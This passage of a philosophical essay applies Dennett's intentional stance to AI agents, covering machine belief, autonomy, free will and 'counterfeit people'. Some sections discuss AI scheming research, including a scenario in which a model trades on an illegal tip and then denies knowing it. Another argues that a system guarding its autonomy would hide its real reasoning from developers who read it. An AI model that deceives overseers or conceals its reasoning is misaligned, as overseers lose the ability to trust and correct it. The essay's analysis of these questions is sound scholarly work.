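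A model could have beliefs in Dennett's sense even if researchers found no such record. Smith and colleagues give the example of a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which one piece moves out of the way so that another can attack. An opponent can learn to expect these attacks, but the program may find each one by searching through possible moves, with no component that represents discovered attacks in general. A model's deceptions might similarly form a pattern that observers could learn to predict, even if they shared no internal signal that a detector could find.

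Other researchers think that talk of models' motives already goes beyond the evidence. In "Lessons from a Chimp" (2025), Summerfield and colleagues compared research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. In their view, the ape researchers relied too much on striking anecdotes and too readily saw human abilities in their animals. They saw similar faults in studies that attribute secret plans to AI models, and called for proper control conditions and clearer theories.

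The cases Smith and colleagues discuss give this criticism some force. In one widely used scenario, a model is told to act as a trading program called Alpha. It receives an illegal tip about a company, and its boss later asks whether it knew anything in advance. If the model trades on the tip and then denies knowing anything, it may be trying to mislead a real person, as a reader who sees a guilty employee would easily assume, or it may be continuing the story that its elaborate instructions set up. The denial doesn't favour either explanation without a second version of the scenario in which they predict different behaviour.

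But the criticism doesn't show that the motives are absent, and it applies equally to confident claims that a model is only role-playing. Levinstein and Herrmann could accept most of it, since anyone who treats belief as an empirical question should want controlled experiments. The remaining disagreement is about how much the existing experiments show, which may vary by model.

### Predicting what has never happened

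Some arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe depend on attributing goals to it. In these arguments, a future system may have a goal that conflicts with what people want, and when it gets the chance it will pursue this goal by doing something harmful that it has never done before. A critic can ask what justifies this prediction. If "it has this goal" means only that attributing the goal has predicted the system's behaviour so far, the evidence comes entirely from situations in which no catastrophe happened. The definition doesn't imply that the predictions will remain accurate in a very different situation.

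A simple calculation shows how little a long record may help. Suppose a shopkeeping program has made a thousand ordinary sales, and an observer is unsure whether it wants profit or praise from customers. By Bayes' rule:

new odds on profit = old odds × P(sales | profit) ÷ P(sales | praise)

Selling popular drinks at fair prices serves both goals. If the two goals predict the sales equally well, the fraction equals 1 and the thousand sales don't change the odds. The goals predict different behaviour only in unusual cases, such as when a customer asks for the whole stock as a gift. If that happens once in ten thousand sales on average, there is less than a 10 per cent chance that the record includes at least one such case.

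Defenders of the intentional stance can reply that a good attribution should predict behavior in new situations as well as old ones, as in Dennett's example of the mouse and the food bar. Explaining why it would do so requires knowing more about the system, such as how it works inside or what sorts of goals its training tends to produce. On this view, that knowledge explains why the intentional stance succeeds, while the stance still explains what people mean by calling the system an agent.

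Both sides therefore accept that predictions of catastrophe need evidence beyond a record of successful predictions. Predictions that a system is safe need it too. If a thousand ordinary sales can't show that a program wants profit more than praise, they also can't show that it would refuse to cheat a customer when cheating was easy and very profitable. People are confident about the mouse because they know a great deal about hungry animals, but they know much less about language models.

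Experiments on prediction suggest that a record that includes unusual situations would help. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a model trained on taxi journeys in Manhattan that predicted the next turn almost perfectly. When researchers introduced possible but unlikely detours, its performance collapsed, and the street map they reconstructed from its predictions contained impossible streets. A model trained on randomly generated games of Othello passed similar tests, but one trained on championship games did not. Random games include many positions that good players avoid, and sensible taxi drivers similarly avoid most routes across a city.

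Like the models in these experiments, which were learning about streets and games, an observer who is learning about a model will learn more from a varied set of odd situations than from many ordinary ones. She could offer copies of a shopkeeping program large bribes, give them false accounts, or tell them that the shop will close tomorrow. But a model is also most likely to treat these situations as fiction. If a copy refuses a bribe of a million dollars for a can of Irn-Bru, it may be honest, or it may have noticed that nobody would offer so much for a soft drink.

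## Autonomy, privacy and free will in machines

People can cope with a machine that has too many degrees of freedom to steer from outside either by predicting its behavior or by putting the controller on board. The second option gives the machine autonomy in Dennett's sense.

### When the signal takes too long

In *Elbow Room*, Dennett used the example of a spacecraft so far away that radio signals take too long for engineers on Earth to steer it. Even to the Moon, a signal takes 1.2 seconds, which ASU News' *Autonomous spacecraft?* (2020) describes as enough to make continuous control from Earth difficult to impossible. An engineer sees where the craft was 1.2 seconds ago, and her command takes another 1.2 seconds to reach it.

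Delay can make helpful feedback harmful. Suppose something knocks a craft 10 metres to the right of its course, and every second the engineer orders a correction equal to the error she sees. With no delay, the craft is back on course after one second. If each correction reflects the error two seconds earlier, the craft gets back on course after three seconds, but more corrections are already on their way. After five seconds it is 20 metres to the left, and after ten it is 40 metres to the right. She could avoid this by making smaller corrections, but then the craft would take longer to recover from every knock.

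A signal to Mars takes about 3 to 22 minutes, depending on where the planets are. A lander takes about seven minutes to descend from the top of the Martian atmosphere to the ground, so it has usually landed or crashed before anyone on Earth knows that the descent has begun.

A spacecraft needs a controller on board for anything that happens faster than a signal can make the round trip to Earth, but people on Earth can still handle slower matters. NASA divided the work this way when it tested a program called Remote Agent on a spacecraft in May 1999. Ground controllers still decided the mission's purpose. MIT Technology Review reports that they gave the program high-level tasks and simulated faults ranging from a faulty camera to a broken thruster. The program dealt with the faults itself and was meant to contact the ground only if its own repairs failed.

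### Moving the operator into the drone

In a 2019 interview, Cashin-Garbutt's *Tackling the hard questions of neuroscience*, Dennett later considered how far such a transfer could go. He imagined a military drone with a human operator on the ground and asked what engineers would have to put on board, and in what order, for the drone to be autonomous once they "cut the puppet strings".

Suppose the drone is searching a mountainside for a missing hiker. The operator has to hand over at least four powers to the drone, starting with sensing. According to Imperfect Cognitions' *growing autonomy 2* (2019), Dennett and the philosopher Keith Frankish began with sensors and a hierarchy of feature detectors when they presented the exercise at a workshop. Low-level detectors might respond to edges and colours, and higher ones to combinations such as a red jacket. The operator then no longer sees the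 raw view. If nobody built a detector for a man under a grey blanket, she may never learn that the drone flew over him.

The drone also has to evaluate what it detects, such as whether a red shape is worth a closer look or whether the wind near the cliff is too strong. The operator can still set general standards, but the drone now makes the individual judgements, and she would disagree with some of them.

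The drone also has to choose among its goals, because searching, avoiding crashes and getting home before the battery runs out conflict with one another. Once it settles these conflicts itself, the operator can't be sure what it will be doing at a given time. Dennett thought self-driving cars would lack most of this power. He told Cashin-Garbutt that such a car would be "very much a slave", whereas a really autonomous one could decide it didn't want to drive people around. He preferred tools that couldn't make that decision.

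The last power is memory of past evaluations. Dennett thought it took a good deal of intelligence to say "It seemed like a good idea at the time" and mean it, though people usually say it to excuse something foolish. The speaker has to remember how things seemed, evaluate that earlier judgement, and change her policy accordingly. If the drone skipped a gully because it judged the wind too dangerous, and the hiker turned out to be there, it could take more risks next time.

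When a designer lets a drone revise its own policies, her earlier tests become less useful. A hundred successful test flights are good evidence about the policies the drone followed on those flights, but weaker evidence about the drone after it has revised them.

### No captain on board

Installing a miniature operator, a component that watches a screen inside the drone and presses the buttons, would leave the engineers with the same task, because that component would need all four powers itself. Philosophers call such an inner operator a homunculus, or little man. In the exercise, Dennett aimed to take the homunculus apart and distribute its work. He made the same point about brains in Shevlin's *Interview with Daniel Dennett*.

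Dennett told Tufts Now that processes pulling in opposite directions control everything people do, from walking to choosing what to think about. He called this competition "pandemonium", a term he borrowed from the computer scientist Oliver Selfridge, who pictured a crowd of demons all shouting to do the job. The winner takes control for a while, and no wise judge chooses it. Millions of Australian termites build an elaborate castle without a leader, whereas Antoni Gaudí planned the Sagrada Família and gave orders to his subordinates. Dennett wondered how a brain like Gaudí's could come from neurons that are each more clueless than a termite.

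In a very simple version, the drone has two competing processes, one for searching and one for going home. Each produces a number, and the drone follows the process with the higher one. Searching always produces 6. Going home produces 10 minus a tenth of the battery's percentage charge, which is 0 when the battery is full and rises above 6 when the charge falls below 40 per cent. The drone then turns back, although nobody wrote an instruction to turn back at 40 per cent.

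The designer of such a drone gives up a single place where she can inspect or change its decisions. Suppose she raises the number for searching to 8 whenever the microphone picks up a cry for help. The drone will then stay out until the charge falls below 20 per cent. If the flight home uses 30 per cent of the charge, she will lose the drone, even though she did not change the part of the program that deals with the battery.

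Dennett denied that a mind needs a central part that understands what is going on. The rule "act on the higher number" is central, but it requires no knowledge of hikers or batteries, so it is compatible with his view even if one calls it a central controller.

Ismael accepts much of this picture, including the claim that many natural systems only appear to be centrally controlled, but rejects Dennett's conclusion about the self. People do seem to govern themselves as wholes. Dennett also gave examples of this. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. In an old Maine joke, a farmer drops a quarter down an outhouse hole and throws a five-dollar bill after it, because he wouldn't climb down there for a quarter.

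Dennett recognised that this kind of self-control requires an agent to treat its own desires and policies as things it can evaluate and change. The drone with two numbers can't do that. It would need another process that tracked those numbers and could adjust them. Even this process need not always succeed, just as people sometimes break their diets.

### Protecting the strings

Sam Harris, who argues in his book *Free Will* (2012) that free will is an illusion, mocked compatibilism with the remark "A puppet is free as long as he loves his strings." In the Amherst lecture, Dennett replied that Harris was right. He wrote that loving one's strings involves protecting them from would-be puppeteers, which requires keeping one's thinking private.

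A captor with a gun controls his victim by using what the victim believes and wants. Someone who can read an agent's thoughts may be able to do the same without a threat, by arranging the situation so that the agent chooses what they want, and the agent may never notice.

Suppose a shopkeeping program will pay up to $40 for a crate of milk, and the wholesaler would accept as little as $25. If neither knows the other's limit, they may settle somewhere in the middle. A wholesaler who can read the program's notes can ask for $39 and collect nearly all of the $15 between the two limits. The program still decides to buy, but the wholesaler has used the program's reasoning to get a higher price.

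Dennett thought that many people had inflated the value of privacy into a desire for absolute unpredictability, which free will doesn't require. A footballer who always shoots penalties to the left will soon stop scoring, but she could instead memorise a long, random-looking list of lefts and rights and follow it. The list settles every shot in advance, but a goalkeeper who hasn't seen it can only guess. Wheeler takes a related point from *Elbow Room*, that an agent can sensibly leave a choice to something practically random so that a competitor can't predict it.

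The footballer needs to hide her plans only from the goalkeeper, and she may well want her teammates to know them. An agent that nobody could predict would find it hard to keep promises or work with anyone. *Evolution Beyond Determinism* (Brincker, 2015) similarly links autonomy to the ability to affect the world by controlling appearances.

Some AI developers read their systems' written reasoning to find plans that don't appear in the final answers. If Dennett is right, reading it also gives developers a way to manipulate those systems, so a system that protected its own autonomy would have an incentive to keep its real reasoning out of the text.

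Dennett's answer to Harris is incomplete, because a puppeteer could build a puppet that guards its strings against everyone except him. The puppet would have privacy from strangers and still do whatever the puppeteer wanted. To decide whether an agent is free, we therefore need to know who already controls it as well as how well it guards against control by others.

Dennett and Harris agreed on more than their exchange suggests. In *Reflections on Sam Harris' "Free Will"*, Dennett accepted that the idea of a will wholly independent of outside causes is incoherent, and harmful because it encourages belief in absolute guilt. *Carl Sagan Fest, featuring Daniel Dennett* (CMU Humanists, 2018) announced a talk for which he set aside the term "free will" as hopelessly entangled in controversy and made autonomy the key concept instead.

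### Three conditions

List keeps the term and asks what a machine would need in order to qualify. He requires three things:

- **Intentional agency:** the system can act towards goals on the basis of beliefs and desires.
- **Alternative possibilities:** there are different courses of action it could take.
- **Causal control:** its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

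A competent adult signing a contract normally meets all three conditions, but a sleepwalker who knocks over a lamp does not. None of the conditions refers to consciousness, which List treats as a separate question.

The language model that ran Anthropic's office shop showed patchy agency, since neither profit nor pleasing customers explains its response to the Irn-Bru offer. But nobody has a workable explanation of its orders that leaves goals out, so it probably meets List's first condition for free will, at least for ordinary purchases. List denies free will to a simple chess computer because a rule that turns each position into the next describes it just as well as goals do.

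The second condition follows from how we explain actions in terms of goals. When we ask why the model put off the Irn-Bru customer rather than selling him the drinks, we assume that it could have sold them. List thinks we make this kind of assumption whenever we explain an action by goals, whether we are asking why a voter chose one party over another or why a car drove through a junction instead of stopping.

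Causal control is harder to establish. An intention makes the difference to an action only if the agent wouldn't have acted without it and would have acted again with the same intention in similar circumstances. The shopkeeper broke its promise to end the discount codes, so either it never had a lasting intention to end them or the intention didn't control what it did.

The shopkeeper's beliefs about stock may have made a difference to its orders. To test this, an experimenter could tell some copies of the model that the refrigerator is full and others that it is nearly empty, in many different wordings. If only the second group orders drinks, whatever the wording, then the beliefs make the difference. They don't if the orders change with the wording instead. The shopkeeper could therefore have causal control over restocking but not over discounts. List allows for this, since he thinks judgements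 of free will may come in degrees.

The philosopher Sven Nyholm objects that people start, supervise and manage such machines, so the machines don't act on their own. List replies that an agent can be dormant between tasks, like a hibernating animal. He also imagines a military drone that watches a coastline for long periods and responds to threats that nobody defined in advance.

According to List, Frank Martela (2025) draws on the same approach to make a bolder claim, that agents built on language models already have "functional free will", which he distinguishes from "physical free will". List broadly agrees with the approach, but he aims to supply the criteria, not to show that any current system meets them. He also avoids Martela's distinction, because "functional" may suggest an inferior kind of free will. In his view, free will is a property of agents and not of their physical parts,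 so there is no physical kind of free will. The office shop only partly supports Martela's claim, because the model did poorly on the third condition.

### What deterministic code leaves open

Ordinary computer code is deterministic. The same program in the same state, given the same input, always does the same thing, so a machine running such code seems never to have more than one option.

Dennett sometimes argued that an agent can be free with only one option. In *Elbow Room* he discussed Martin Luther, who is supposed to have said, when asked to renounce his criticism of the Church, "Here I stand; I can do no other." People still regard this as a free choice. List thinks Luther could have renounced his criticism, but only by abandoning his values, which he wasn't prepared to do. Since List holds that free will requires real alternatives, he has to show that an agent running deterministic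 code can have them.

List argues that what is possible for a system depends on the level at which one describes it. Suppose an ordering program has an internal counter that runs from 1 to 10. When milk is low, it orders from one supplier if the counter is at 7 or below, and from another if it is higher. Given the program's exact state, including the counter, only one order is possible. But a description in terms of beliefs and goals includes only the program's belief that milk is low and its desire for more, which are consistent with either order. List holds that free will concerns possibilities at this higher level, where a system can have alternatives even if every step of its code is deterministic.

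Even a tossed coin has alternatives of this kind, since it can land either way if one ignores the details of the toss. The condition of intentional agency excludes the coin, which has no goals. The ordering program is a harder case, because its beliefs and goals explain why it ordered milk, but the counter determined which supplier got the order. A description coarse enough to leave two possibilities open may leave out whatever determines which one occurs. Similarly, when a language model picks each word partly at random, several replies are possible, but the randomness gives the model no more control over which one it produces.

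List gives a better example from his own habits. He dislikes alcohol and always orders a non-alcoholic drink at restaurants. His friends can predict this, but the choice is still his, because his preference explains it. But a full description of his beliefs and desires leaves only one drink he will order. "He could have had wine" then has to mean something like "wine was on the menu, and he would have ordered it if he had wanted it". This is what people usually mean, and it can be true of a machine. Incompatibilists will object that he couldn't have wanted it, given everything that made him who he is.

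Being made of mindless parts doesn't show that a machine can't be free, since human beings are made of mindless cells. In a passage from *Freedom Evolves* that Brincker quotes, Dennett calls the hunch "that the whole cannot be freer than its parts" an illusion. The pilotless drone illustrates his point, since it can change course to save its battery and none of its transistors can. Brincker agrees that freedom evolved gradually, but thinks this history fits poorly with the determinism that Dennett was willing to accept.

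### Whether the conditions are enough for responsibility

On List's account, free will is necessary for responsibility but not sufficient, so a machine could meet all three of his conditions for free will and still be absurd to blame. He thinks that great apes probably have free will but largely lack the moral understanding that responsibility requires.

Dennett set a higher standard for free will itself. He told Cashin-Garbutt that it is "the moral competence of an autonomous agent", and compared having it to belonging to a club. The club excludes small children and animals, because nobody can persuade them with reasons or explain to them why they shouldn't do something. He also compared free will to money, which is real but exists only because people maintain a shared understanding of it. An ape therefore has free will by List's definition but not by Dennett's. Much of this disagreement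 is about what "free will" means, because both of them would say that the ape makes choices and that nobody should put it on trial.

Dennett's standard is more useful for deciding whether to hold a machine responsible. A responsible agent must be able to tell good reasons from bad ones and keep acting on the good ones. The office shopkeeper responded to reasons, since it accepted a customer's argument against the employee discount. But it also gave discounts to customers who asked without a good reason, and it soon stopped acting on the argument it had accepted.

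It also has to be able to learn from blame, which requires a memory of past evaluations, the last capacity the drone acquired. If nothing carries over from one conversation to the next, scolding a shopkeeping program today won't improve its prices tomorrow. Someone who can change the program would have to improve them, and it makes more sense to hold that person responsible.

### Goals that someone else installed

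A different objection, from a New Hampshire Public Radio commentary (2017), is that even the smartest computers are our tools, so "their intentions are our intentions". A self-driving car may intend to avoid an obstacle, but only because people designed it to. On this view, a machine whose goals came from its makers is still under their control, even if it operates well on its own.

One reply is Dennett's distinction between causing and controlling. If engineers lose contact with a spacecraft, it may go on pursuing the goal they gave it, but they can't correct it any more than a marksman can correct a bullet after firing it. List makes a similar comparison with corporations, which can make choices of their own even though people set them up. A charity may follow the purpose in its charter long after its founders have died and can no longer control it.

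People also start with goals they didn't choose, which come from their genes and upbringing. List points out that if free will required control over everything that shaped one's character, nobody would have it.

The philosopher Derk Pereboom used an imaginary man called Plum to argue against this reply. Neuroscientists have programmed Plum to reason selfishly, and as a result he decides to commit a murder. He acts on his own desires and thinks the matter over, yet he doesn't seem responsible. Pereboom argued that Plum doesn't differ in any relevant way from someone whose character results from ordinary deterministic causes, so that person isn't responsible either. In *Response to De Caro, Lavazza, Lemos, and Pereboom*, Dennett recommended that philosophers set aside science fiction about neuroscientists who manipulate people and look at how friends, acquaintances and laws actually help and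 hinder people.

This is reasonable advice about people, since nobody has programmed them as the neuroscientists programmed Plum, but it is much less convincing for machines. The case that Dennett could dismiss as fiction is close to ordinary practice in the AI industry, where a company that trains a language model decides what goals it would like the model to have, tests the results, and trains the model again if they are wrong.

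Whether the makers can still change a model's goals matters more than where those goals came from. The company that trained a model can usually retrain it, replace it or switch it off. Those powers give the company a good deal of control over a model in use, and would do so even if the model had come up with all its goals itself. If the company gave up those powers, the model would be as free of its makers as the lost spacecraft.

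A spacecraft that nobody controls might still be unable to question its goals. Wheeler reports three measures of autonomy from the philosopher Margaret Boden: how far an agent's own experience has shaped the mechanisms that direct it, how far those mechanisms arose within it rather than from someone else's design, and how far it can reflect on them and change them. Wheeler adds that a fully autonomous agent must be able to arrive at its own plan of life and revise it in light of evidence. Someone brought up to join the family business may do so after seriously considering other careers, and the goal is then hers even though her parents gave it to her. A spacecraft that can't consider any goal except mapping Mars will keep mapping it, unable to ask whether the map is worth making.

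## Dennett's advice on AI and the habit of seeing minds

Dennett thought engineers could in principle build a machine able to question its own goals, but he advised them not to. In 2019 he told Shevlin that his motto was "Smart tools, not artificial colleagues", because people can control tools but not colleagues. He later told Tufts Now that artificial colleagues, if anyone managed to make them, would be "precisely as autonomous as we are", and that people are very dangerous. People at least grow up among other people and learn from them how to behave. Dennett thought it would be reckless to give machines so much autonomy without being sure they would have the same chance to learn.

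### Tools and colleagues

*Will AI Achieve Consciousness?* (Dennett, 2019), a magazine version of Dennett's essay "What Can We Do?", started from a warning by Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics. Wiener wrote that machines were "helpless by themselves" and that the danger was that some people would use them to control others. Dennett agreed that they were helpless, because AI systems did not yet have the goals or strategies to think critically about their own thinking. He concluded that they weren't agents, since nobody could move them by giving them reasons.

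This is a narrower use of "agent" than in his Nijmegen lectures, where he had counted robots as agents. In 2019 he was denying that machines belonged with responsible adults, who can listen to an argument and change what they do.

On Dennett's account, you can reason with a colleague but can't control one, and the reverse is true of a tool. A machine can be hard to control without being much like a colleague, as the language model that ran Anthropic's office shop shows. It fits neither description, because Andon Labs did not choose its prices, and reasoning with it about the discount codes had no lasting effect.

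Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, use the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues goals with some autonomy while people set its objectives and limits. Luna, the program running the shop in Cow Hollow, fits this description because Andon Labs set its aim and its budget.

Dennett's own test for a real colleague was whether it could sign a binding contract on its own behalf rather than for an owner, and he asked students in a seminar to specify a robot that could. He thought this was difficult because such a robot would be too hard to hurt. If it broke its promise, locking it up would hardly bother it, and dismantling it would not kill it as long as someone had a copy of its software. He asked readers to imagine people who could back themselves up every Friday, dive off a high bridge on Saturday, and return on Sunday with no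 memory of the fall.

Nobody can lock up a company either, but companies can still sign contracts because a court can take their money. A robot with a bank account could also lose its money, but that would deter it only if it cared about the money and couldn't make itself stop caring. Dennett saw the same problem with prison, which would work only if designers gave robots a wish to roam that the robots couldn't switch off. The office shopkeeper sold at a loss even though its instructions included a warning about bankruptcy.

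### Counterfeit people

In 2019 Dennett was less worried about humanlike AI than about people mistaking simpler systems for it. He recalled that Joseph Weizenbaum, who made the early chatbot ELIZA, was dismayed at how easily such a shallow program persuaded people that they were having a heart-to-heart conversation. Dennett partly blamed the Turing test, because it gave AI developers the goal of fooling a judge. He called humanlike touches in a product "false advertising". He wanted the operators of powerful AI systems to need licences, as pharmacists and crane operators do. Applicants would have to show that they could find a system's weaknesses and gaps.

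By May 2023, when he published an essay in The Atlantic, Dennett was much more alarmed. Programs could now pass as human online, and he called them "counterfeit people". In the extracts in Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*, he describes them as "the most dangerous artifacts in human history" and says the law should forbid making them or passing them on. Most of the world's currencies use a pattern called the EURion constellation to stop forgers, and he wanted developers to mark AI output in a similar way, so that phones and televisions could warn their users. He proposed "horrific penalties" for disabling the marks, and wanted companies to be liable for any misuse of their products.

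The comparison with money helps explain why fakes harm more than their immediate victims. Suppose that answering a stranger's message brings a benefit of 1 if the stranger is real, and costs 10 if it is a program after your savings. If a fraction *p* of strangers are real, answering pays on average only when

*p* × 1 > (1 − *p*) × 10

which means that more than ten in every eleven strangers must be real. If one in ten is a fake, a sensible person will ignore all of them, including the nine who are genuine. Dennett feared something like this for democracy. He expected counterfeit people either to talk citizens into harmful policies or to make them stop paying attention altogether.

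Schliesser (2023), in *Counterfeit digital persons*, takes the risk seriously but doubts the comparison with counterfeit money. Counterfeit coins harmed rulers, who relied on controlling the currency, but he thinks it isn't obvious that the coins did society much damage. They sometimes helped trade when gold and silver were scarce. He points out that passwords, identity cards and in-person voting already limit what a fake person can do. He worries that governments might overreact and create a surveillance society to stop people from taking the wrong systems for persons.

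Some remedies carry more of this risk than others. Requiring everyone to prove their identity before posting online would make it harder for counterfeit people to post, but real people would lose their anonymity. Marking AI output would burden the public much less, but it depends on developers cooperating, and someone running their own copy of a model could leave the mark out.

In *We URGENTLY need a federal law forbidding AI from impersonating humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus sides with Dennett, who sent him the essay the night before Marcus testified to the US Senate in 2023. Three years later, Marcus writes that such a law is urgent because anyone with enough data can fake anybody's appearance for almost nothing.

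### Taking the stance and resisting it

Dennett had recommended the intentional stance for half a century, so his warning about it surprised some readers. In a passage Schliesser quotes from the Atlantic essay, Dennett says that people naturally treat anything that seems to talk sensibly as a person, and that this is "almost impossible to resist, even for experts". A Daily Nous commenter asked what Dennett could say to someone who finds it useful to treat counterfeit people as if they were real.

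Dennett could say that the intentional stance is a method of prediction, and that people should keep it only where its predictions succeed. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she is dreading an interview, and it replies that it will be thinking of her tomorrow. If she treats it as a friend, she will predict that its next message will be kind, and she will probably be right. She will also predict that it will spend the morning wondering how she got on. She should drop that second prediction, because the chatbot will do nothing in that conversation until she types again, unless someone has set the program to run by itself. People who overestimate what a machine understands often make the same mistake of treating its success at one thing as evidence about others they haven't tested.

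He could also reply that being an intentional system doesn't make something a person. As Schliesser points out, Dennett had held since 1971 that every person is an intentional system, but the converse doesn't follow. Predicting that a chess program will defend its queen doesn't commit anyone to giving the program legal rights. So Dennett can accept that a chatbot has some beliefs and still object when it poses as a human being.

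Dennett's wording in The Atlantic obscures this distinction. He describes treating something as a person as "adopting what I have called the 'intentional stance'", but someone can use the stance to predict which mousehole a mouse will choose without treating the mouse as a person.

Schliesser separates the intentional stance as a research tool from the stance as an everyday habit, although Dennett thought they differed only in degree. Researchers choose to adopt the stance and can check how well it predicts, so they can follow the advice to drop it where it fails. That advice is less helpful to a lonely person chatting to a program, who never decided to adopt the stance. If the habit is as strong as Dennett believed, people will need outside help, such as the laws he proposed.

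Dennett also thought that training people to resist the habit would do moral harm. In the 2019 essay he called the ability to resist treating an apparent person as a person "an ugly talent" that reeked of racism. Someone who spends all day ignoring a chatbot's pleas might find it easier to ignore a human being's, so it makes sense to put much of the responsibility on the designers who add the humanlike touches.

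### When people see minds in machines

Psychologists have tried to measure how readily people take the intentional stance towards machines. In *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, Marchesi and colleagues (2019) developed a questionnaire with 34 items, each showing three photographs of a humanoid robot called iCub. Each item had a slider with a mechanical description of the robot's behaviour at one end and a mental one at the other. If iCub reached for a ball, for example, the two descriptions might be that its sensors detected the ball and that it wanted to play.

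Marchesi and colleagues collected answers online from 106 people. The items had an internal consistency of 0.83, where 1 is perfect, so they seem to measure much the same tendency. Neither participants' education nor whether iCub was alone or with others affected the scores. Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska (2021), in *The Intentional Stance Test-2*, developed and validated a successor in two further studies, because people differ in how likely they are to take the stance.

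Choosing the mental description doesn't show that someone thinks the robot has a mind. An engineer might choose "it wants to play" simply because it is a convenient way to describe the robot's behavior.

Irony may be a better test, because people understand it only if they see that a speaker means something other than the literal words. *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance* (2025) examined brain responses to irony attributed to AI. The responses suggested that people took the intentional stance only partly.

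The way a company presents a chatbot may also affect how people see it. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (2025) reports an experiment in which describing the models as companions changed the mental capacities people attributed to them. This supports Dennett's complaint about advertising.

The style of the conversation may matter less. In *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?*, Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) had language models play users with different characteristics, who chatted with assistants that differed in memory and social style. They scored each message for signs that its writer attributed a mind to itself or to the other party. On average, nine of the thirteen user characteristics raised the simulated users' attribution of a mind to the assistant, while the assistant's social style barely changed it. Instructions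 to be sycophantic made the assistant attribute more of a mind to itself.

Language models simulated all the users in these conversations, and the results changed with the model used. The experiment shows how language models simulate different kinds of user, and Yan and colleagues would need human participants to test whether people behave the same way. If they did, removing a chatbot's friendly manner would do little to change what they believe about it.

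Dennett worried most that people would give machines too much authority. He told Cashin-Garbutt that people would overestimate AI systems' comprehension and give the systems more influence over decisions than they deserve. Freire and colleagues describe a directly relevant study by Colombatto, Birch and Fleming. Participants who credited ChatGPT with more knowledge, memory and reasoning were more likely to accept its advice. Those who credited it with emotions and feelings were slightly less likely to accept it, and believing it was conscious was not associated with accepting more advice.

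So believing that a chatbot has feelings may be a different problem from trusting it too much. The study doesn't show whether trust in ChatGPT or the belief that it knows a lot came first, since people may form that belief after getting good advice from it.

Freire and colleagues also report three experiments by Shaw and Nave with 1,372 participants, who could consult an AI assistant while answering puzzles from an adapted Cognitive Reflection Test. The first answer that comes to mind in such puzzles is usually wrong. Good advice improved people's results, but bad advice made them worse than those of people with no assistant. Consulting the assistant raised people's confidence even when it led them to wrong answers. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender". They did not test whether humanlike features cause it, and people can follow a machine's bad advice without thinking that it has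 a mind, as drivers do with satellite navigation.

### How to talk about machines

Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, argues that the intentional stance "has created a major problem" for AI. He says people instinctively and wrongly assume that a language model has beliefs, feelings and even consciousness. Models encourage this mistake by producing phrases such as "I feel" and "I believe", which are common in their training text. Worden adds that the companies selling the models may not want to correct it, because it makes their products popular.

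He denies that models have beliefs mainly on the grounds that only digital electronics happens inside the computer. List's point about levels of description answers this, since a complete account of a brain's cells wouldn't mention beliefs either.

Worden has a better argument, based on how conversation works. Speakers rely on what linguists call common ground, the facts that both take as settled. If Fred is the only person in sight and someone says "he will come", the listener knows who "he" is. Worden thinks language models have only patterns of words and no stable common ground, so they can switch from one set of assumptions to another in the middle of a reply.

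Users can count how often a model contradicts something it accepted a few messages earlier. Frequent contradictions would be a good reason to stop attributing settled beliefs to it. But the claim that models have only patterns of words is hard to reconcile with the Othello model's internal record of the board.

Worden's standard for accepting a theory would even support some talk of machine beliefs. He says we should believe a theory only if it accounts for more information in the data than it takes to state, which is close to Dennett's test for a real pattern. By that standard, it is reasonable to attribute a goal to a program if doing so predicts enough of its behavior. Worden would reply that nobody can safely extend such a theory beyond the cases tested, since a tiny change in a neural network's input might completely change its output. That is a good reason not to treat the goal as a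 guarantee of safety, but it may still predict the program's behavior well in ordinary use.

Freire and colleagues are more tolerant of mental language. They accept it as useful shorthand if speakers make clear how far it applies and don't go from describing what a system does to claiming there is a mind behind it. Where it might mislead, they suggest replacing "the AI system knows the answer" with "the AI system's output contains that answer". They also discuss other researchers' proposal to call a model's written reasoning "intermediate computations".

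Replacing a description of what a program wants with a description of its output can lose information. Knowing that a chess program wants to win helps an opponent predict its play, but knowing that its output contains moves doesn't.

Freire and colleagues describe the intentional stance as a practical strategy that assumes nothing about a system's real nature. This description fits Dennett's 1971 view but not the bolder view he took later in *True Believers*. People who accept the later view can still use Freire and colleagues' advice about shorthand, but they can't say that such language is always only "as if".

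The review also considers Attah's proposal that language models have communicative intentions in a weak sense, based on "degrees of freedom within a system of choices". Freire and colleagues think it remains open whether having many possible outputs is enough. Dennett's account of control suggests it isn't, because a degree of freedom is only an opportunity for control. A program that picked words at random would have a huge number of possible outputs but no intention to communicate anything.

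The philosopher Alva Noë distinguishes more sharply between computers and living things. In the WNYC commentary *Is The Concern Artificial Intelligence — Or Autonomy?*, he says that computers' intentions are really ours, whereas even the most primitive organism seems to have interests of its own, such as food and survival.

This account works well for a self-driving car but less well for the office shopkeeper, since nobody at Anthropic or Andon Labs intended it to sell tungsten cubes at a loss. Noë could call the sales a malfunction, like a car swerving for no reason. But the shopkeeper was also responding to its customers' requests, and an observer who wants to predict its next bad deal has to consider what it seems to be aiming at, whatever its makers intended.

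Noë and Dennett agree that people may come to depend too much on machines. Noë's example is car mechanics, who now rely on diagnostic computers. He writes that if the electricity failed for good, people would be back in the nineteenth century without the skills their ancestors used to live in it.

### How Dennett's forecasts have fared

Dennett told Cashin-Garbutt in 2019 that deep-learning systems "don't set their own goals, their own explorations" and can't really solve new problems. Developers also use deep learning, which trains large neural networks on examples, to make the language models inside today's agents. These agents set many intermediate goals. The lead agent at Andon Labs' café had to find a barista, for example, and Luna had to get a particular shop ready within a budget. Nobody could have copied the solutions from old text. Dennett's claim is therefore no longer true of intermediate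 goals, and his doubt about new problems looks too strong.

Andon Labs still chose the overall aim of each business, so Dennett's claim may hold for such aims. But it matters more, for machines as for people, whether an agent can reconsider its original aims. Luna's choice of stock doesn't show whether it could decide that running a shop was a mistake.

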